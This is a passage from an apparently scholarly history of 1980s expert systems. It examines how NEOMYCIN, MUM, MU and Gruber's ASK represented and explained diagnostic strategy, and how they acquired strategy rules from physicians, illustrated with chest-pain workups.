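TEIRESIAS also helped experts by comparing each new rule with patterns in the existing ones. In an example about investments, an expert adds a rule that recommends high-technology stocks for clients in the 50% tax bracket who follow the market closely. TEIRESIAS reports that most such rules also mention the client's investment experience, and offers to add a condition about it. This makes a program easier to extend, but TEIRESIAS detects only that similar rules usually include a condition, not what the condition is for. In MYCIN, it would have suggested a screening clause for the same reason as a medical one.

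### From teaching to NEOMYCIN

Clancey ran into these problems while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had planned to reuse MYCIN's existing explanations, and found it "completely surprising" how little they helped students. A physician who consults MYCIN needs advice on one patient and may be able to judge that advice without knowing how to produce it, but a student needs to learn the diagnostic plan to manage the next case alone.

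In *NEOMYCIN* (1981), Clancey and Letsinger reorganised and extended MYCIN's knowledge to separate what its rules had mixed together. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to unravel them, which shows how little anyone else could learn from the rules alone.

NEOMYCIN keeps its diagnostic procedure separate from its medical knowledge, which consists of a map of diseases and rules that link findings to them. The procedure consists of tasks, each with metarules for carrying it out. According to Hasling and colleagues, there were 30 tasks and 74 metarules by 1983, and none of them mentioned medicine. These metarules do more than Davis's. Besides choosing among individual rules, they choose among lines of reasoning, and they can make the program ask a question, apply a medical rule or start another task. Together they took over most of the work of MYCIN's inference engine,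 which had always chained backward. Clancey modelled the strategy on one physician's diagnostic reasoning, whereas Gruber later designed ASK to obtain strategies from experts through dialogue with the program.

The task "pursue hypothesis", for example, calls "test hypothesis", which looks for evidence about a disease, and "refine node", which moves on to more specific diseases below it on the map. Two of the metarules for pursuing a hypothesis are to consider its common causes and then its unusual ones, if there are any. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the entries labeled as unusual causes on the map, such as the gram-negative rods, adds them to its list and pursues each in turn. The same metarule would find other causes for another disease, whereas Davis would have needed a new metarule for each infection.

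"Test hypothesis" also relies on labels. MYCIN represented the connection between a finding and a disease only with a number. NEOMYCIN adds a label for whether the finding immediately brings the disease to mind, is an earlier step in causing it, or merely makes it more likely.

For programs that choose by weights, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* recommends replacing each weight with the descriptions that would generate it. MOLGEN, a program that planned genetics experiments, needed this remedy. Its designer, Mark Stefik, intended it to look for differences first, then sketch a plan, then fill in the details. But he expressed this strategy as numerical priorities, so MOLGEN could have explained its order of work only by reporting that one task had a higher priority than another.

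NEOMYCIN used numbers to represent its beliefs, but words to explain why it asked a question. At one point in a consultation, its belief values were 0.564 for a virus and 0.421 for chronic meningitis.

### The explanation of one question

The patient in that consultation was again called Mary, a woman of 42 with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN's questions included these:

| Question | Task | Reason for asking |
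|---|---|---|
| 3. How severe is the headache? | Describe a new finding more fully | Severity is a characteristic feature of headaches |
| 4. Does she have a fever? | Test for infection | Fever is strongly associated with infection |
| 11. Does she have a risk factor for tuberculosis? | Test for tuberculosis | It may be an earlier step in causing the disease |
| 12. Are there signs of damage to one part of the nervous system? | Test for tuberculosis | They are general evidence for the disease |
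| 13. Are her defences against infection weak? | Test for tuberculosis | This is general evidence for the disease |
| 14. Has a biopsy ever shown granulomas? | Test for tuberculosis | They make the disease more likely |
| 17. Has she been in hospital recently? | Complete the medical history | General questions remain that could help |

Granulomas are small clumps of inflamed tissue, which tuberculosis can cause. When the user types WHY at question 14, NEOMYCIN replies that it is trying to decide whether Mary has tuberculosis, and that a history of granulomas makes this more likely. HOW then produces an outline of the whole test, which shows that the program first applied a rule about a risk factor, then two rules about general evidence, and is now applying a third. After each answer, it considered the implications of any new finding. Typing WHY again moves up to the task that called the test,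 and so on towards the overall diagnosis.

Hasling and colleagues built these replies from a record of every task the program starts and every metarule that succeeds. WHY reports the condition that made the metarule apply, and HOW reports the metarule's action. As with BB1's plan, the program uses the same metarules to choose a question and to explain it.

The user can also ask for an abstract version of an explanation. For question 3, the abstract version is that the program can ask about a characterising feature of the finding it is considering. This explanation would apply to diagnosing a broken machine as well as a headache. The reason given for question 17, that a few general questions might help, shows a different advance over MYCIN. After its routine opening questions, MYCIN asked only for information that some rule needed, so it could never have given this reason.

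Hasling and colleagues describe trials of these explanations in one sentence, reporting that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. They do not report how many people took part, what the participants did, or whether they learned more than they would have from MYCIN. The finding is awkward for a program intended for students, who are still learning those concepts.

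### Whether the strategy is a good one

An explanation can accurately describe what a program does without justifying it. Hasling and colleagues illustrate the kind of explanation they wanted with an imagined program that must determine whether a patient takes penicillin, but first asks whether she takes any medication. The program explains that it asks a general question before a specific one when possible. A sceptical physician could reply that asking about penicillin would be quicker.

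Whether the physician is right depends on figures that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the program has *n* drugs to ask about, and the chance that the patient takes any medication is *p*. Asking about each drug directly takes *n* questions. Starting with the general question takes 1 + *pn* on average, because the program can skip the rest if the answer is no. If there are five drugs and *p* is 0.6, the general question reduces the average from 5 to 4. If penicillin is the only drug that matters, it raises the average from 1 to 1.6. A program that has only the policy cannot distinguish these cases, but it could do so with a very simple calculation of the expected number of questions.

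Hasling and colleagues planned, as future work, to explain why the metarules came in a particular order and what justified them. In places there was no justification. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, NEOMYCIN tried the different kinds of connection between findings and diseases in an arbitrary order because Clancey had no theory for ranking them. The program also considered diseases at the same level of the map before more specific ones. This was a strategy, but it existed only in the order of the metarules, much as MYCIN's had existed in the order of its clauses.

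NEOMYCIN's purpose partly explains this. Clancey and Letsinger designed it as a psychological model of diagnosis, so that a teaching program could interpret what students did. A faithful model of how people diagnose will reproduce their bad habits as well as their good ones. *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* later counted NEOMYCIN among the most successful examples of reasoning under uncertainty and credited its control strategy. That opinion was based on a survey of programs, not on a test comparing NEOMYCIN's way of choosing questions with another.

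NEOMYCIN gives people more control than MYCIN. A teacher who wants it to ask about risk factors last can move one metarule instead of searching through dozens of medical rules. The change will affect every disease the program tests, but the teacher can describe the effect beforehand, which was seldom possible with Hearsay-II's parameters.

The teacher would have more trouble getting NEOMYCIN to prefer cheap or safe tests. The terms Clancey lists for use in metarules, such as cause, subtype, location and trigger, concern how diseases develop and how findings relate to them. None represents price, pain or danger. Somebody would have had to add those features before any metarule could make NEOMYCIN put off an angiogram, as the physician in Cohen's chest-pain case did.

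## MUM and MU: planning a diagnosis with named control features

NEOMYCIN could not delay an angiogram because it had no terms for price, pain or danger. Cohen and his colleagues made such terms the basis of MUM (Management of Uncertainty in Medicine), a program that chose questions, tests and treatments for patients with chest or abdominal pain. Its strategies came from Paul Berman, an internist. He also distinguished retrospective diagnosis, in which the physician already has all the evidence and interprets it, from prospective diagnosis, in which the physician decides what to find out next and how to care for the patient in the meantime.

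MUM did prospective diagnosis. According to *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty*, its builders wanted it to ask every necessary question, and no unnecessary ones, in the right order. They treated a correct diagnosis as secondary. For comparison, they had a diagram of the workup for angina, which Cohen reports took several days of interviews with an internist to produce. MUM had to arrive at the same sequence by reasoning about what each test could show and what it would cost, rather than by following a stored copy of the diagram.

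### Evidence and belief

MUM's knowledge forms a network with data at the bottom and diseases at the top. Simple functions turn data into evidence, so a patient who smokes three packs a day counts as a heavy smoker. Clusters, in the middle of the network, are groups of findings that physicians recognise as significant together. For instance, sudden shortness of breath unrelated to exercise suggests a clot in the lungs.

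Belief in a cluster or disease has one of seven levels: disconfirmed, strongly detracted, detracted, unknown, supported, strongly supported and confirmed. ("Detracted" means that the evidence counts against it.) MYCIN combined the evidence for every conclusion with the same formula. In MUM, each cluster and disease has its own combining function, usually a set of rules that the expert supplies. The group published part of the function for esophageal spasm:

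| Finding | Belief in esophageal spasm |
|---|---|
| A barium swallow (an X-ray of the gullet) shows a spasm | Confirmed |
| Vasodilators or nitroglycerin relieve the pain | Strongly supported |
| The pain grows for more than ten minutes | Supported |
| Nitroglycerin does not relieve the pain | Detracted |
| The pain is brief | Detracted |
| A barium swallow shows no spasm | Disconfirmed |

A physician can see which finding led to a level of belief, and can change that line of the table without affecting any other disease. In the table, relief from vasodilators strongly supports a spasm, but Cohen treats it as strong evidence for angina too. In the chest-pain case from the start of this subject, a trial of the drugs may therefore do little to tell the two diseases apart, although it still protects the patient cheaply.

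The rules can also disagree. If nitroglycerin relieves a brief pain, one rule marks spasm as strongly supported and another marks it as detracted. Such patients must be common, since angina usually lasts less than ten minutes and responds to the same kind of drug. The group took such a conflict as a sign that the expert had overlooked a case and should add a rule for it. They argued that only a few combinations of findings mattered in practice. But four findings with seven levels each can combine in 2,401 ways, and the group admitted that specifying belief for many findings at once confused both the expert and the programmer.

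### What a test could show

The program can also use the same rules to determine what a test could achieve before anyone performs it. Cohen and his colleagues called this the role of the evidence. A barium swallow is both potentially confirming and potentially disconfirming, because one result would confirm a spasm and the other would rule it out. A trial of nitroglycerin is only potentially supporting or detracting. An EKG can confirm angina but cannot rule it out.

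Evidence can also "trigger" a disease by adding it to the list of candidates, as pain after eating does for esophageal spasm. "Modifying" evidence affects how hard the program pursues a disease. High cholesterol, for example, makes MUM investigate angina more aggressively.

Cohen saw control features such as these as the successors to endorsements, the symbolic reasons for belief in his earlier programs. They avoid one weakness of endorsements, whose English names might have little to do with what a program did. The role "potentially confirming", for example, is defined by the rules in the combining function, from which the program derives it.

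MUM can also treat a disease as dangerous whatever its probability, so the expert can revise the danger and the belief separately. MYCIN's rule about burns had combined the two, since its certainty factor was higher partly because *Pseudomonas* was so dangerous. MUM also gives each test a cost, but at first this rating covered money, discomfort and risk together, which is the kind of merging that Cohen objected to in decision analysis. The group planned to separate them.

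### Four phases of a diagnosis

MUM's planner, the part that chooses actions, ran on a blackboard system influenced by BB1. It works in a cycle. It selects a phase of the diagnosis, uses that phase's focus policy to choose which diseases to work on, and uses its planning criteria to choose an action. It may plan a second action that depends on the result of the first. Once the user supplies the results, MUM updates its beliefs and checks whether another phase now applies. The version described in 1987 had four phases:

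| Phase | When it applies | Focus policy | Planning criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get general picture | There are no candidate diseases | None | Evidence that could trigger a disease, preferably at low cost |
| Initial assessment | Some evidence has triggered a disease | The triggered diseases | Only low-cost evidence, preferably with a strong role |
| Deal with critical possibilities | A critical disease is unresolved | The critical diseases | Rule them out if possible, otherwise gather support; start cheaply, but let money and discomfort increase as needed |
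| Discriminate strongest hypotheses | More than one disease has support | The most plausible diseases | Evidence that separates them, starting cheaply |

The following steps, for a man of 45 who has chest pain when he exercises, are worked out from MUM's rules, not taken from a recorded session. MUM's first questions cover his age, sex and complaint, since these cost nothing to obtain and could trigger many diseases as hypotheses. Here they trigger angina, which starts the initial assessment. The next questions are how long the pain lasts, whether eating brings it on, whether he smokes and whether heart disease runs in his family. An EKG is also allowed in this phase because Cohen counts it as very inexpensive, but it shows nothing. A stress test might reveal more, but it costs too much for this phase.

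Suppose the man's smoking and family history support angina. MUM treats a dangerous disease with at least some support as critical, so it switches to "deal with critical possibilities". It now tries to rule out angina, still starting with the cheapest evidence but no longer limited to it. MUM orders the stress test because it can count for or against coronary artery disease and costs less than an angiogram.

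In the internist's diagram, a trial of vasodilators comes before the stress test. The group was still working on MUM's treatment and prognosis phases in 1987, and their absence also affects what happens after the test. If the stress test leaves angina strongly supported, MUM looks only for evidence that could confirm it. It stops when it has confirmed a disease and no critical ones remain, so it would go on to the angiogram. A physician might well treat the man without absolute confirmation, and the treatment phase was meant to let MUM do the same.

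The third phase handles the instruction "never mind the expense" better than the weight of 0 in the earlier three-test example, which stayed in force for later patients. MUM forbids expensive evidence only during the initial assessment. That limit ends when a critical disease triggers the third phase, and it applies again during the next patient's initial assessment. Even after the limit ends, MUM starts with the cheaper tests instead of going straight to the most informative one.

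In the fourth phase, MUM looks for evidence that changes belief in two diseases at once. For instance, pain brought on by eating supports esophageal spasm and counts against angina. When a test to confirm one disease is expensive, MUM can also look for a cheaper way to rule out the other. This works only if the patient has just one of them, but a man at risk of heart disease may have both.

Starting with cheap tests has a drawback too, since a program that always does so will sometimes run tests in the wrong order. In Shafer's example, the $100 test should come first if the disease it detects is more than ten times as likely as the one the $10 test detects.

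Another of MUM's rules selects a potentially supporting test over a potentially confirming one if the confirming test costs more. The rule doesn't specify how much more, so a one-dollar difference is enough. A physician can read this rule and object to it, but correcting it means deciding how much the stronger evidence is worth, a judgement that decision analysis would also require.

### Features defined from other features

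MUM's phases were easy to describe but slow to change. The expert once explained that initial assessment made little sense for very dangerous diseases, because a test's power to separate the possibilities then mattered more than its cost. He could say this in a moment, but the program represented features such as criticality only as Lisp code, and each phase took a day or two to write and debug. The group considered this an unacceptable delay for the expert. Even simple strategies often took hours, according to a second report with the same title, *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1990).

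The group therefore removed the medical knowledge from MUM and turned what was left into MU, a tool for building similar programs. MU stores features as readable definitions. A static feature, such as the price of a test, stays the same throughout a consultation. A datum, such as the result of an EKG, comes from the user. MU calculates dynamic features, such as belief in a disease, from other features. Focus features are lists of everything that meets some condition. One is the differential, the physician's list of diseases still under consideration. In MU, it contains every disease that evidence has triggered and the program has neither confirmed nor disconfirmed.

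Whether a disease is critical depends on other features, including how dangerous it is and how strongly the evidence supports it. The expert decides in advance which diseases are dangerous, but support for them changes during a consultation, so MU recalculates which ones are critical after each answer. Every disease inherits the same definition of criticality, so a physician who thinks the program orders expensive tests too readily can change the definition in one place, for instance by requiring strong support. The immediate effect is that a dangerous disease with only moderate support no longer justifies an expensive test.

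But the change may do more than the physician intended. Suppose that, for the man whose smoking and family history support angina, no other disease has any support. Angina no longer counts as critical, so the third phase does not apply. The fourth doesn't apply either, because it needs at least two supported diseases. That leaves the initial assessment, which allows only cheap evidence, so the program never orders a stress test, which the physician may only have wanted to delay. Named features don't prevent such surprises, but the physician can find this one by reading the conditions of four phases. To find the effect of a changed weight, the physician would have to recalculate the score of every test.

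### Why this test, and what if?

MU can also answer questions about features. Cohen lists five kinds:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| The current state | Is angina critical? |
| How to change a feature | How can I lower belief in gallbladder disease cheaply? |
| What to focus on | Which diseases are both triggered and dangerous? |
| The effects of a fact | For which diseases does the patient's age affect belief? |
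| Several changes at once | What would separate angina from esophageal spasm? |

The 1987 report has a sixth kind of question, the hypothetical. An example is whether a stress test could still affect belief in angina if a trial of drugs relieves the pain.

MU finds the answers in the combining functions. One version of the angina function has a rule that certain EKG changes confirm the disease. When asked which tests might confirm angina, MU finds this rule and names the EKG, unless the patient has already had one. When asked what a negative EKG would change, MU lists everything in the network that the result would affect. If the EKG has already come back negative, MU reports that nothing would change.

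Cohen and his colleagues designed these queries for planners to use when choosing actions, but a programmer could use the same answers to build explanations for physicians. If a physician asked why the man needs a stress test, the program could report that angina is critical because it is dangerous and his risk factors support it, and that a stress test may count against angina and costs less than an angiogram. A program that stored only one total per test could report only that the stress test had the highest total. It also could not determine whether it would still recommend the test if the man did not smoke, because the total does not record how smoking affected it.

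A decision-analytic program that kept its whole model could answer the question about smoking by changing the fact and recalculating. It would also include how likely a test is to show a given result, which MUM's roles leave out. An EKG and an angiogram are both potentially confirming, but an EKG between attacks will probably show nothing, while an angiogram gives a definite answer.

The group described MU as providing "qualitative versions" of some concepts from decision analysis, including the utility of evidence. They also planned a form of sensitivity analysis to show which facts or intermediate conclusions the current belief in a disease depended on most. This would help a physician find the weak points in a diagnosis, but it would not show how far the price of a test or the danger of a disease could change before the program chose differently, which a decision analyst would usually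 want to know.

### How well MUM worked

In 1987, the group reported that MUM asked questions in a reasonable order but sometimes focused on the wrong disease. They said this did not yet concern them because the program was still new. They also thought MUM resembled a programming environment more than a medical expert system.

The 1990 report is more favourable. It describes MUM as moderately successful at distinguishing atypical angina from esophageal spasm, one of the most difficult distinctions in internal medicine. It also says that MUM asked the questions an expert would ask, in the same order and for the same reasons. The two assessments may refer to different versions of the program, since the earlier report covers work up to January 1986 and the later one continues to February 1989.

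Neither assessment reports the number of patients or how often MUM departed from the expert's order, whereas Gorry had reported an agreement rate of over 90% for his kidney program. As in Gorry's work, matching an expert does not show that patients did better, since Berman had supplied MUM's strategies.

Agreement on reasons would be a stronger result than agreement on choices alone, because two physicians can order the same test for different reasons and then disagree about the next patient. Checking for this would require recording the expert's reasons for each step before seeing MUM's, and neither assessment mentions such a comparison.

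The evidence that MU was easier to change is similar. The group reported that they quickly rebuilt MUM's phases in MU and spent most of their effort defining features. They gave no time to compare with the day or two each phase had taken before.

### Choosing one step at a time

Berman appeared to plan two or three actions at a time. MUM chose the best action for the patient's current state and planned at most one further step. The 1990 report uses an example called the cascade effect to show what MUM's shorter planning can miss. Unless a stress test completely clears the patient, the physician must order an angiogram. Almost everyone has some blockage of the coronary arteries, and nobody knows how much is too much. The angiogram may therefore lead to surgery on someone who does not have coronary artery disease.

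Suppose, with invented figures, that a stress test costs $200 and has a 40% chance of leading to a $2,000 angiogram, while a trial of drugs costs $300 and doesn't commit the physician to anything else. A program that compares only immediate costs will choose the stress test, although its average cost with the angiogram included is $200 + 0.4 × $2,000 = $1,000. An expected-utility calculation would include the angiogram if somebody had put it in the decision tree.

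Cohen and his colleagues replied that suitable preferences could often take the place of looking ahead. For example, they preferred to try drugs before an angiogram because drugs are cheaper and safer, and also because they help show whether an angiogram is necessary and postpone the decision about surgery. A program that follows such preferences one step at a time can produce a workup that looks planned.

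The last two reasons concern later steps, so the expert who states them has already looked ahead for the program. This works only for consequences the expert has foreseen. The group thought they had been lucky with chest pain, because its workup contains few traps.

### Strategy frames

Rules that select a single action also made it hard to write small plans, such as doing test A and then either B or C depending on the result. Cohen, Jeff DeLisio and David Hart developed strategy frames, which stay in control for many steps, as MUM's phases did. Each frame has separate entries, called slots, for when the strategy applies, which problems to deal with first, what to do, how to tell whether the strategy is working and when to stop. The group had found similar strategies in several earlier programs, including Hearsay-II and NEOMYCIN, and hoped programmers could reuse them.

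They thought another diagnostic program would be uninteresting, so they tried the frames on a simulated fast-food restaurant. Its seven employees could move between stations such as the grills, the fryers and the cash registers. A frame called "shuffle" applied when a food item was running short. It moved an employee to the station that made the item, and released the employee when the shortage ended, or sooner if other stations needed help.

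When several frames applied, the program rated each one, mainly by the number and seriousness of the problems it could fix, and ran the one with the highest rating. It therefore used a single number to choose between strategies that were individually easy to read, much as BB1 used a combined rating to choose between actions.

The group adjusted the slots and ran the simulation again on the same 100 batches of orders:

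| Settings | Average wait for a cashier | Average wait for food |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with surpluses first | 0.27 | 12.2 |
| Deal with shortages first | 0.08 | 6.5 |
| Also move cashiers more readily and use idle employees first | 0.42 | 5.8 |

The figures are in the simulation's units of time. The first improvement was easy to predict, since the restaurant was usually short of food and surpluses were of little concern. For the second, the group noticed that customers hardly waited to order. They reasoned that a slightly longer wait for a cashier would slow the arrival of orders at the kitchen, but the wait for food fell only a little.

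After that, most of their attempts to predict the effect of a change failed. An employee who moved to the grill could no longer make drinks, and the shortage of drinks might then cause another move. The program did not calculate these effects when it rated the frames, so strategy frames kept a plan in force for longer but did not solve the problem of looking ahead. The slots had readable names, unlike the tuned constants in Hearsay-II's equation, but after the first large improvements the group still could not tell what changing them would do.

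## ASK: turning an expert's reasons into strategy rules

MU made the terms of a strategy readable, but a programmer still had to write the strategy. Thomas Gruber, Cohen's doctoral student, wanted physicians to do this themselves. Between 1987 and 1989 he developed ASK (Acquiring Strategic Knowledge), which ran a diagnostic program until the physician objected to the program's choice of action. ASK then prompted the physician for reasons and turned them into a strategy rule.

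Physicians found it hard to state a general strategy, but they could say why they would order one test instead of another for a particular patient. Gruber could instead have asked for complete workups, like those MUM's expert had already supplied, but a workup written for one patient may not suit the next, and it fails as soon as one test result is unavailable. It also records the order of the steps but not the reasons for it.

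### Propose, filter and select

ASK stored what it learned as strategy rules, which link a kind of situation to a class of suitable actions. Gruber modelled them on NEOMYCIN's metarules and wrote their conditions in terms of MU's control features. A propose rule puts actions on a list, a filter rule removes some of them, and a select rule picks out the best of those that remain. (Gruber's own name for a propose rule is "focus rule".) His chest-pain program had rules such as these:

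| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Propose | If no disease is under consideration, propose general questions, such as age and sex |
| Propose | If some disease is under consideration, propose any action that could provide evidence about it |
| Filter | Remove any action the program has already carried out |
| Select | While taking the history, select cheap actions that could bring a new disease to mind |

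The program shows the user the final list and treats everything on it as equally good. The user picks one action and enters the result, and the program applies all its rules again.

Gruber used a relation he called shadowing for cases where two select rules favour different actions. If a rule matches an action, the program ignores the more general rules that it shadows. A rule is more general if it mentions fewer features or accepts a wider range of values. Suppose one rule selects cheap actions and another selects cheap actions that could suggest a disease. If asking where the pain is fits the second rule, the program ignores the first and does not select a cheap test that fits only the first. If no action fits the second rule, the program applies the first.

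Gruber described shadowing as a "symbolic alternative" to a formula that combines the rules' recommendations into one measure of utility. Shadowing needs no weights, but it gives the second rule precedence because that rule is more specific, and a more specific rule is not necessarily more important. A physician who adds a condition to narrow a rule may also raise its rank.

### From an objection to a rule

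*Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty* reproduces the screens from a demonstration. The user had worked through the cheap questions about a patient with chest pain, and the program listed seven next steps: a barium swallow, an EKG, a gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) with a biopsy, a trial of nitroglycerine, a stress test, an upper GI series (X-rays of the upper digestive tract) and a trial of vasodilators. All seven could provide evidence about the diseases under consideration, and the program had no rule for choosing among them.

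Instead of picking one, the user chose to teach the program. ASK first collected a critique by prompting the user to say whether some of the actions were better than others, whether some should not have been on the list, or whether something was missing. The user chose the first answer, then named the EKG as an action the program should have recommended and the upper GI series as one it should not have.

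ASK then worked out how the existing rules had treated the two examples, a step Gruber calls credit assignment. A propose rule had put both on the list, and no select rule had separated them. The program therefore needed a new select rule that matched the EKG but not the upper GI series and took precedence over the rule that had let both through. If the EKG had been missing from the list, ASK would have looked for a new propose rule instead.

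To get the justification, ASK then displayed facts about the tests and diseases, and the user clicked on the relevant ones. ASK had already filled in the program's own reasons, which were that the current goal was to gather evidence and that both tests could provide some. The user added that the cost of the EKG was low. Gruber (1991), in *Interactive Acquisition of Justifications*, later described this method as turning a question about why into questions about what. The user only has to recognise the facts that belong in an explanation, rather than compose one.

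The user also wanted to say that an EKG is quick, but the program had no feature for time. ASK prompted the user for the new feature's name and kind, giving an example of each kind. The user named it "time required", classified it as an attribute of actions, like cost, and gave it eight possible values from "immediate" to "months". ASK then displayed a table of diagnostic tests, and the user entered a few minutes for an EKG and a day for an upper GI series.

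ASK now had reasons for preferring one particular test to another, and it generalised them. It replaced the EKG with any action that had the same features. Another rule already treated cost as an upper limit, so ASK changed the cost condition from "low" to "low or less". It had no similar rule for time, so it asked whether the user would still choose the EKG if it were immediate or took an hour, a few hours or a day. The user accepted everything up to a few hours.

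Finally, ASK translated the rule into English for the user to check. In slightly plainer words, the program should select an action if:

- it is currently gathering evidence about the diseases under consideration,
- the action could provide such evidence,
- the cost of the action is low or less, and
- the action takes a few hours or less.

ASK also reported that the program would now recommend only the EKG. The user could accept the rule or go back and change the reasons.

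The disappearance of nitroglycerine from the list is somewhat suspicious, because its cost was also low in another of Gruber's sessions and a trial of it is not slow. It probably failed to match because it is a treatment and the table of times had entries only for diagnostic tests. The final check shows the user that nitroglycerine is gone, but not why.

### Accepting a higher cost for stronger evidence

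ASK could also acquire exceptions to a rule. In a second session, the first results suggested that the patient might have a very serious condition that needed an immediate diagnosis. The program recommended low-cost sources of evidence, including nitroglycerine. The user objected that it should have chosen the medium-cost stress test, because finding out whether the patient had one of the critical diseases mattered more than cost.

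No single feature expressed this reason, but two features could be combined to express it. One listed the critical diseases, and the other found the potentially conclusive evidence for any list of diseases. With a few clicks, the user applied the second feature to the first, and the stress test was the only action that qualified. ASK then wrote a rule to select any action that could provide conclusive evidence about a critical disease, regardless of cost.

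ASK uses the words "cost ignored" in this rule to determine that the rule shadows the one about low-cost evidence. If a disease is critical and a conclusive test is available, the program recommends that test. Otherwise it goes back to low-cost evidence.

The rule is too broad, however. If an angiogram were also available and could settle the diagnosis, it would match the rule as well as the stress test does. The program would then offer the two as equals, although the angiogram is far more expensive, painful and risky. MUM's phase for critical diseases at least started with the cheaper tests. The user could object again and ASK would produce another rule, but only after a case had exposed the problem.

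Gruber explained these tradeoffs in terms of utility theory. The strength of the evidence, the cost and the time required are the dimensions of a space. Each select rule defines a region of that space in which the program ranks all actions equally, and shadowing places some regions above others. The regions have sharp borders, so under the EKG rule a test that takes a few hours is as good as one that takes a few minutes, but a test that takes a day does not qualify, however cheap it is.

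A detailed policy can need many such regions. MU's cost feature had seven levels, from "free" to "not insured". A physician might need seven rules to set the longest acceptable time at each level, or 21 if the rules also distinguished three strengths of evidence. A weighted sum would need only three weights, once somebody had scored the levels of each attribute. Most of the 21 combinations may never arise in practice, so a method that learns from actual disagreements is attractive. But the weighted sum ranks the actions even in cases that nobody has considered, whereas ASK's rules leave those actions tied.

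### What the explanations left out

When the user asked why the program had chosen the actions on its list, it answered with the clauses of the matching rule, filled in with the details of the case. For the EKG, the answer would be that the program is gathering evidence about the diseases under consideration, that an EKG could provide some, that its cost is low and that it takes a few minutes. These are the user's own reasons in almost the same words, and they are the conditions the program checked before recommending the EKG. A physician whose clinic has a long wait for EKGs can see that the entry for time is wrong and correct it.

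Gruber could use such a simple method because a strategy rule depends only on the current state of the case. An explanation therefore did not have to describe an unfinished plan. For the same reason, ASK could not relate a choice to a larger purpose, whereas NEOMYCIN did so when a user typed WHY a second time.

The explanations also left out shadowing, a more serious gap that Gruber mentions in a note. For the patient with the critical disease, the program explains that it recommends the stress test because the test could provide conclusive evidence about that disease. The old rule about low-cost evidence is still there, and nitroglycerine still satisfies all its conditions, so a physician who reads that rule will expect to find nitroglycerine on the list. The program omitted it because the new rule shadowed the old one, but the explanation does not mention this.

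The explanation includes the clauses, which show why the stress test qualifies, but omits the shadowing, which shows why it was chosen over nitroglycerine. The program had this information, since each rule came with a list of the rules it shadowed. It could have filled the gap with one more sentence, saying that nitroglycerine also qualified but that the program ignores cost when a disease is critical.

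Users found shadowing confusing, and Gruber suggests this was because it did not fit the simple idea that a situation leads directly to an action. His own example is hard to follow. He writes that a rule selecting cheap evidence, which accepts both cheap and free actions, shadows a rule that accepts only free ones. But by his definition the second rule should take precedence because it is narrower. As he describes it, a free question would have no advantage over a cheap one. A physician who wrote a rule about free evidence almost certainly did not intend that.

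### Trials with two physicians

Gruber first used ASK himself to rebuild MUM's strategy from scratch. Then the physician who had supplied that strategy tried ASK. He started from a general strategy and added his own rules in sessions like the two above. This is some evidence that an expert could do part of the work without a programmer. MUM's programmers had needed a day or two for each phase, but Gruber does not report how long the physician's sessions took or how many rules they produced.

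The physician then taught a colleague to use ASK. The colleague wanted the program to finish the history and physical examination before it ordered any tests, a sensible policy that a select rule could have expressed as a preference for history questions. From his answers, however, ASK concluded that it needed a filter rule, and it wrote one that removed diagnostic tests from every list. The two rules have the same effect at first:

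| Rule | While history questions remain | When none remain |
|---|---|---|
| Select history questions | The program suggests history questions | The program suggests tests |
| Filter out tests | The program suggests history questions | The program suggests nothing |

The mistake became apparent only when the program had run out of history questions and had nothing more to suggest. Listing the recommended actions in ASK's final check could not have caught it, because both rules produced the same list during that check. The colleague's answers may have been only slightly wrong. In conversation, "I would rather you asked about the history" and "you should not have suggested a test" are nearly the same complaint, but in ASK's first menu they led to different kinds of rule.

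A rule that removes diagnostic tests is short and readable, but to steer the program with it, the colleague also needed to know that filtering is permanent and selecting is not. Gruber thought ASK's friendly interface had made this harder. Davis's TEIRESIAS presented its rules as rules, so users knew they had to learn how rules worked. ASK appeared to accept ordinary explanations, so a user could misunderstand what it would do with them.

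Users could also make a rule too broad by forgetting to mention a reason, since each reason adds a condition that narrows the rule. For example, early in a workup, a physician chooses tests because they are cheap, even if they reveal little. If the physician does not mention that this applies only to the early stage, the rule will also recommend cheap tests later, when a more expensive test or a treatment would be better. A human assistant would probably infer the restriction.

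Gruber partly remedied this by starting with general rules from an engineer. The conditions in these rules already distinguished the stages of a workup, so ASK could add them to the user's list of reasons automatically. He also considered keeping old cases and testing each new rule against them. This would work for a fixed feature, such as the time a test requires, because someone could fill it in afterwards. But for a feature that changes during a consultation, ASK would have to save all the information the program had at each decision.

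### Strategies that did not fit the rules

Gruber also tested the strategy rules by rebuilding NEOMYCIN's strategy with ASK. The rules and MU's features could in principle reproduce everything NEOMYCIN did, but an engineer was needed to make them do so.

Strategy rules cannot call one another the way NEOMYCIN's tasks can, or store a value for another rule to use later. The engineer therefore had to create special features for the disease NEOMYCIN was considering and for the diseases it had already pursued. MUM's medical knowledge also lacked NEOMYCIN's map of diseases, so somebody would have had to reorganise it before any rule could move from a disease to a more specific one.

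Most of the effort thus went into the features. ASK helped a physician define "time required" because that feature closely resembled cost, but it could not help with one such as "potentially conclusive evidence", which had to be programmed by someone who knew how MU worked internally. The physician could enter the second objection in a few clicks because a programmer had already done that work. Choosing good features is difficult even for specialists. Gruber cites Ross Quinlan, who spent three months finding suitable features of chess positions for a learning program that then produced its decision tree in seconds.

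Other strategies did not suit rules that choose one action at a time. MYCIN had to choose a set of drugs that together covered all the likely organisms, so the value of one drug depended on the others. Ten drugs make 1,023 possible sets, and Gruber did not think it practical to treat each set as a separate action.

When Gruber tried to model the decisions of ONCOCIN, another Stanford program, for cancer treatment, the reason for giving a drug was often that it was part of the next combination in the patient's protocol. A program could turn this into a readable rule and an accurate explanation, but a physician would not learn from it why the drug should work. Gruber thought it unrealistic to expect more from the experts, since such protocols are experiments testing whether a treatment works.

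He accepted these restrictions deliberately. *The acquisition of strategic knowledge*, his dissertation, concludes that making a rule language less expressive can make its rules easier to acquire. The trials partly support this. A physician could teach ASK preferences about individual tests, but the second physician could not teach it a simple instruction about the order of a whole workup, and expressing NEOMYCIN's strategy required an engineer.

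### Rules and expected utility

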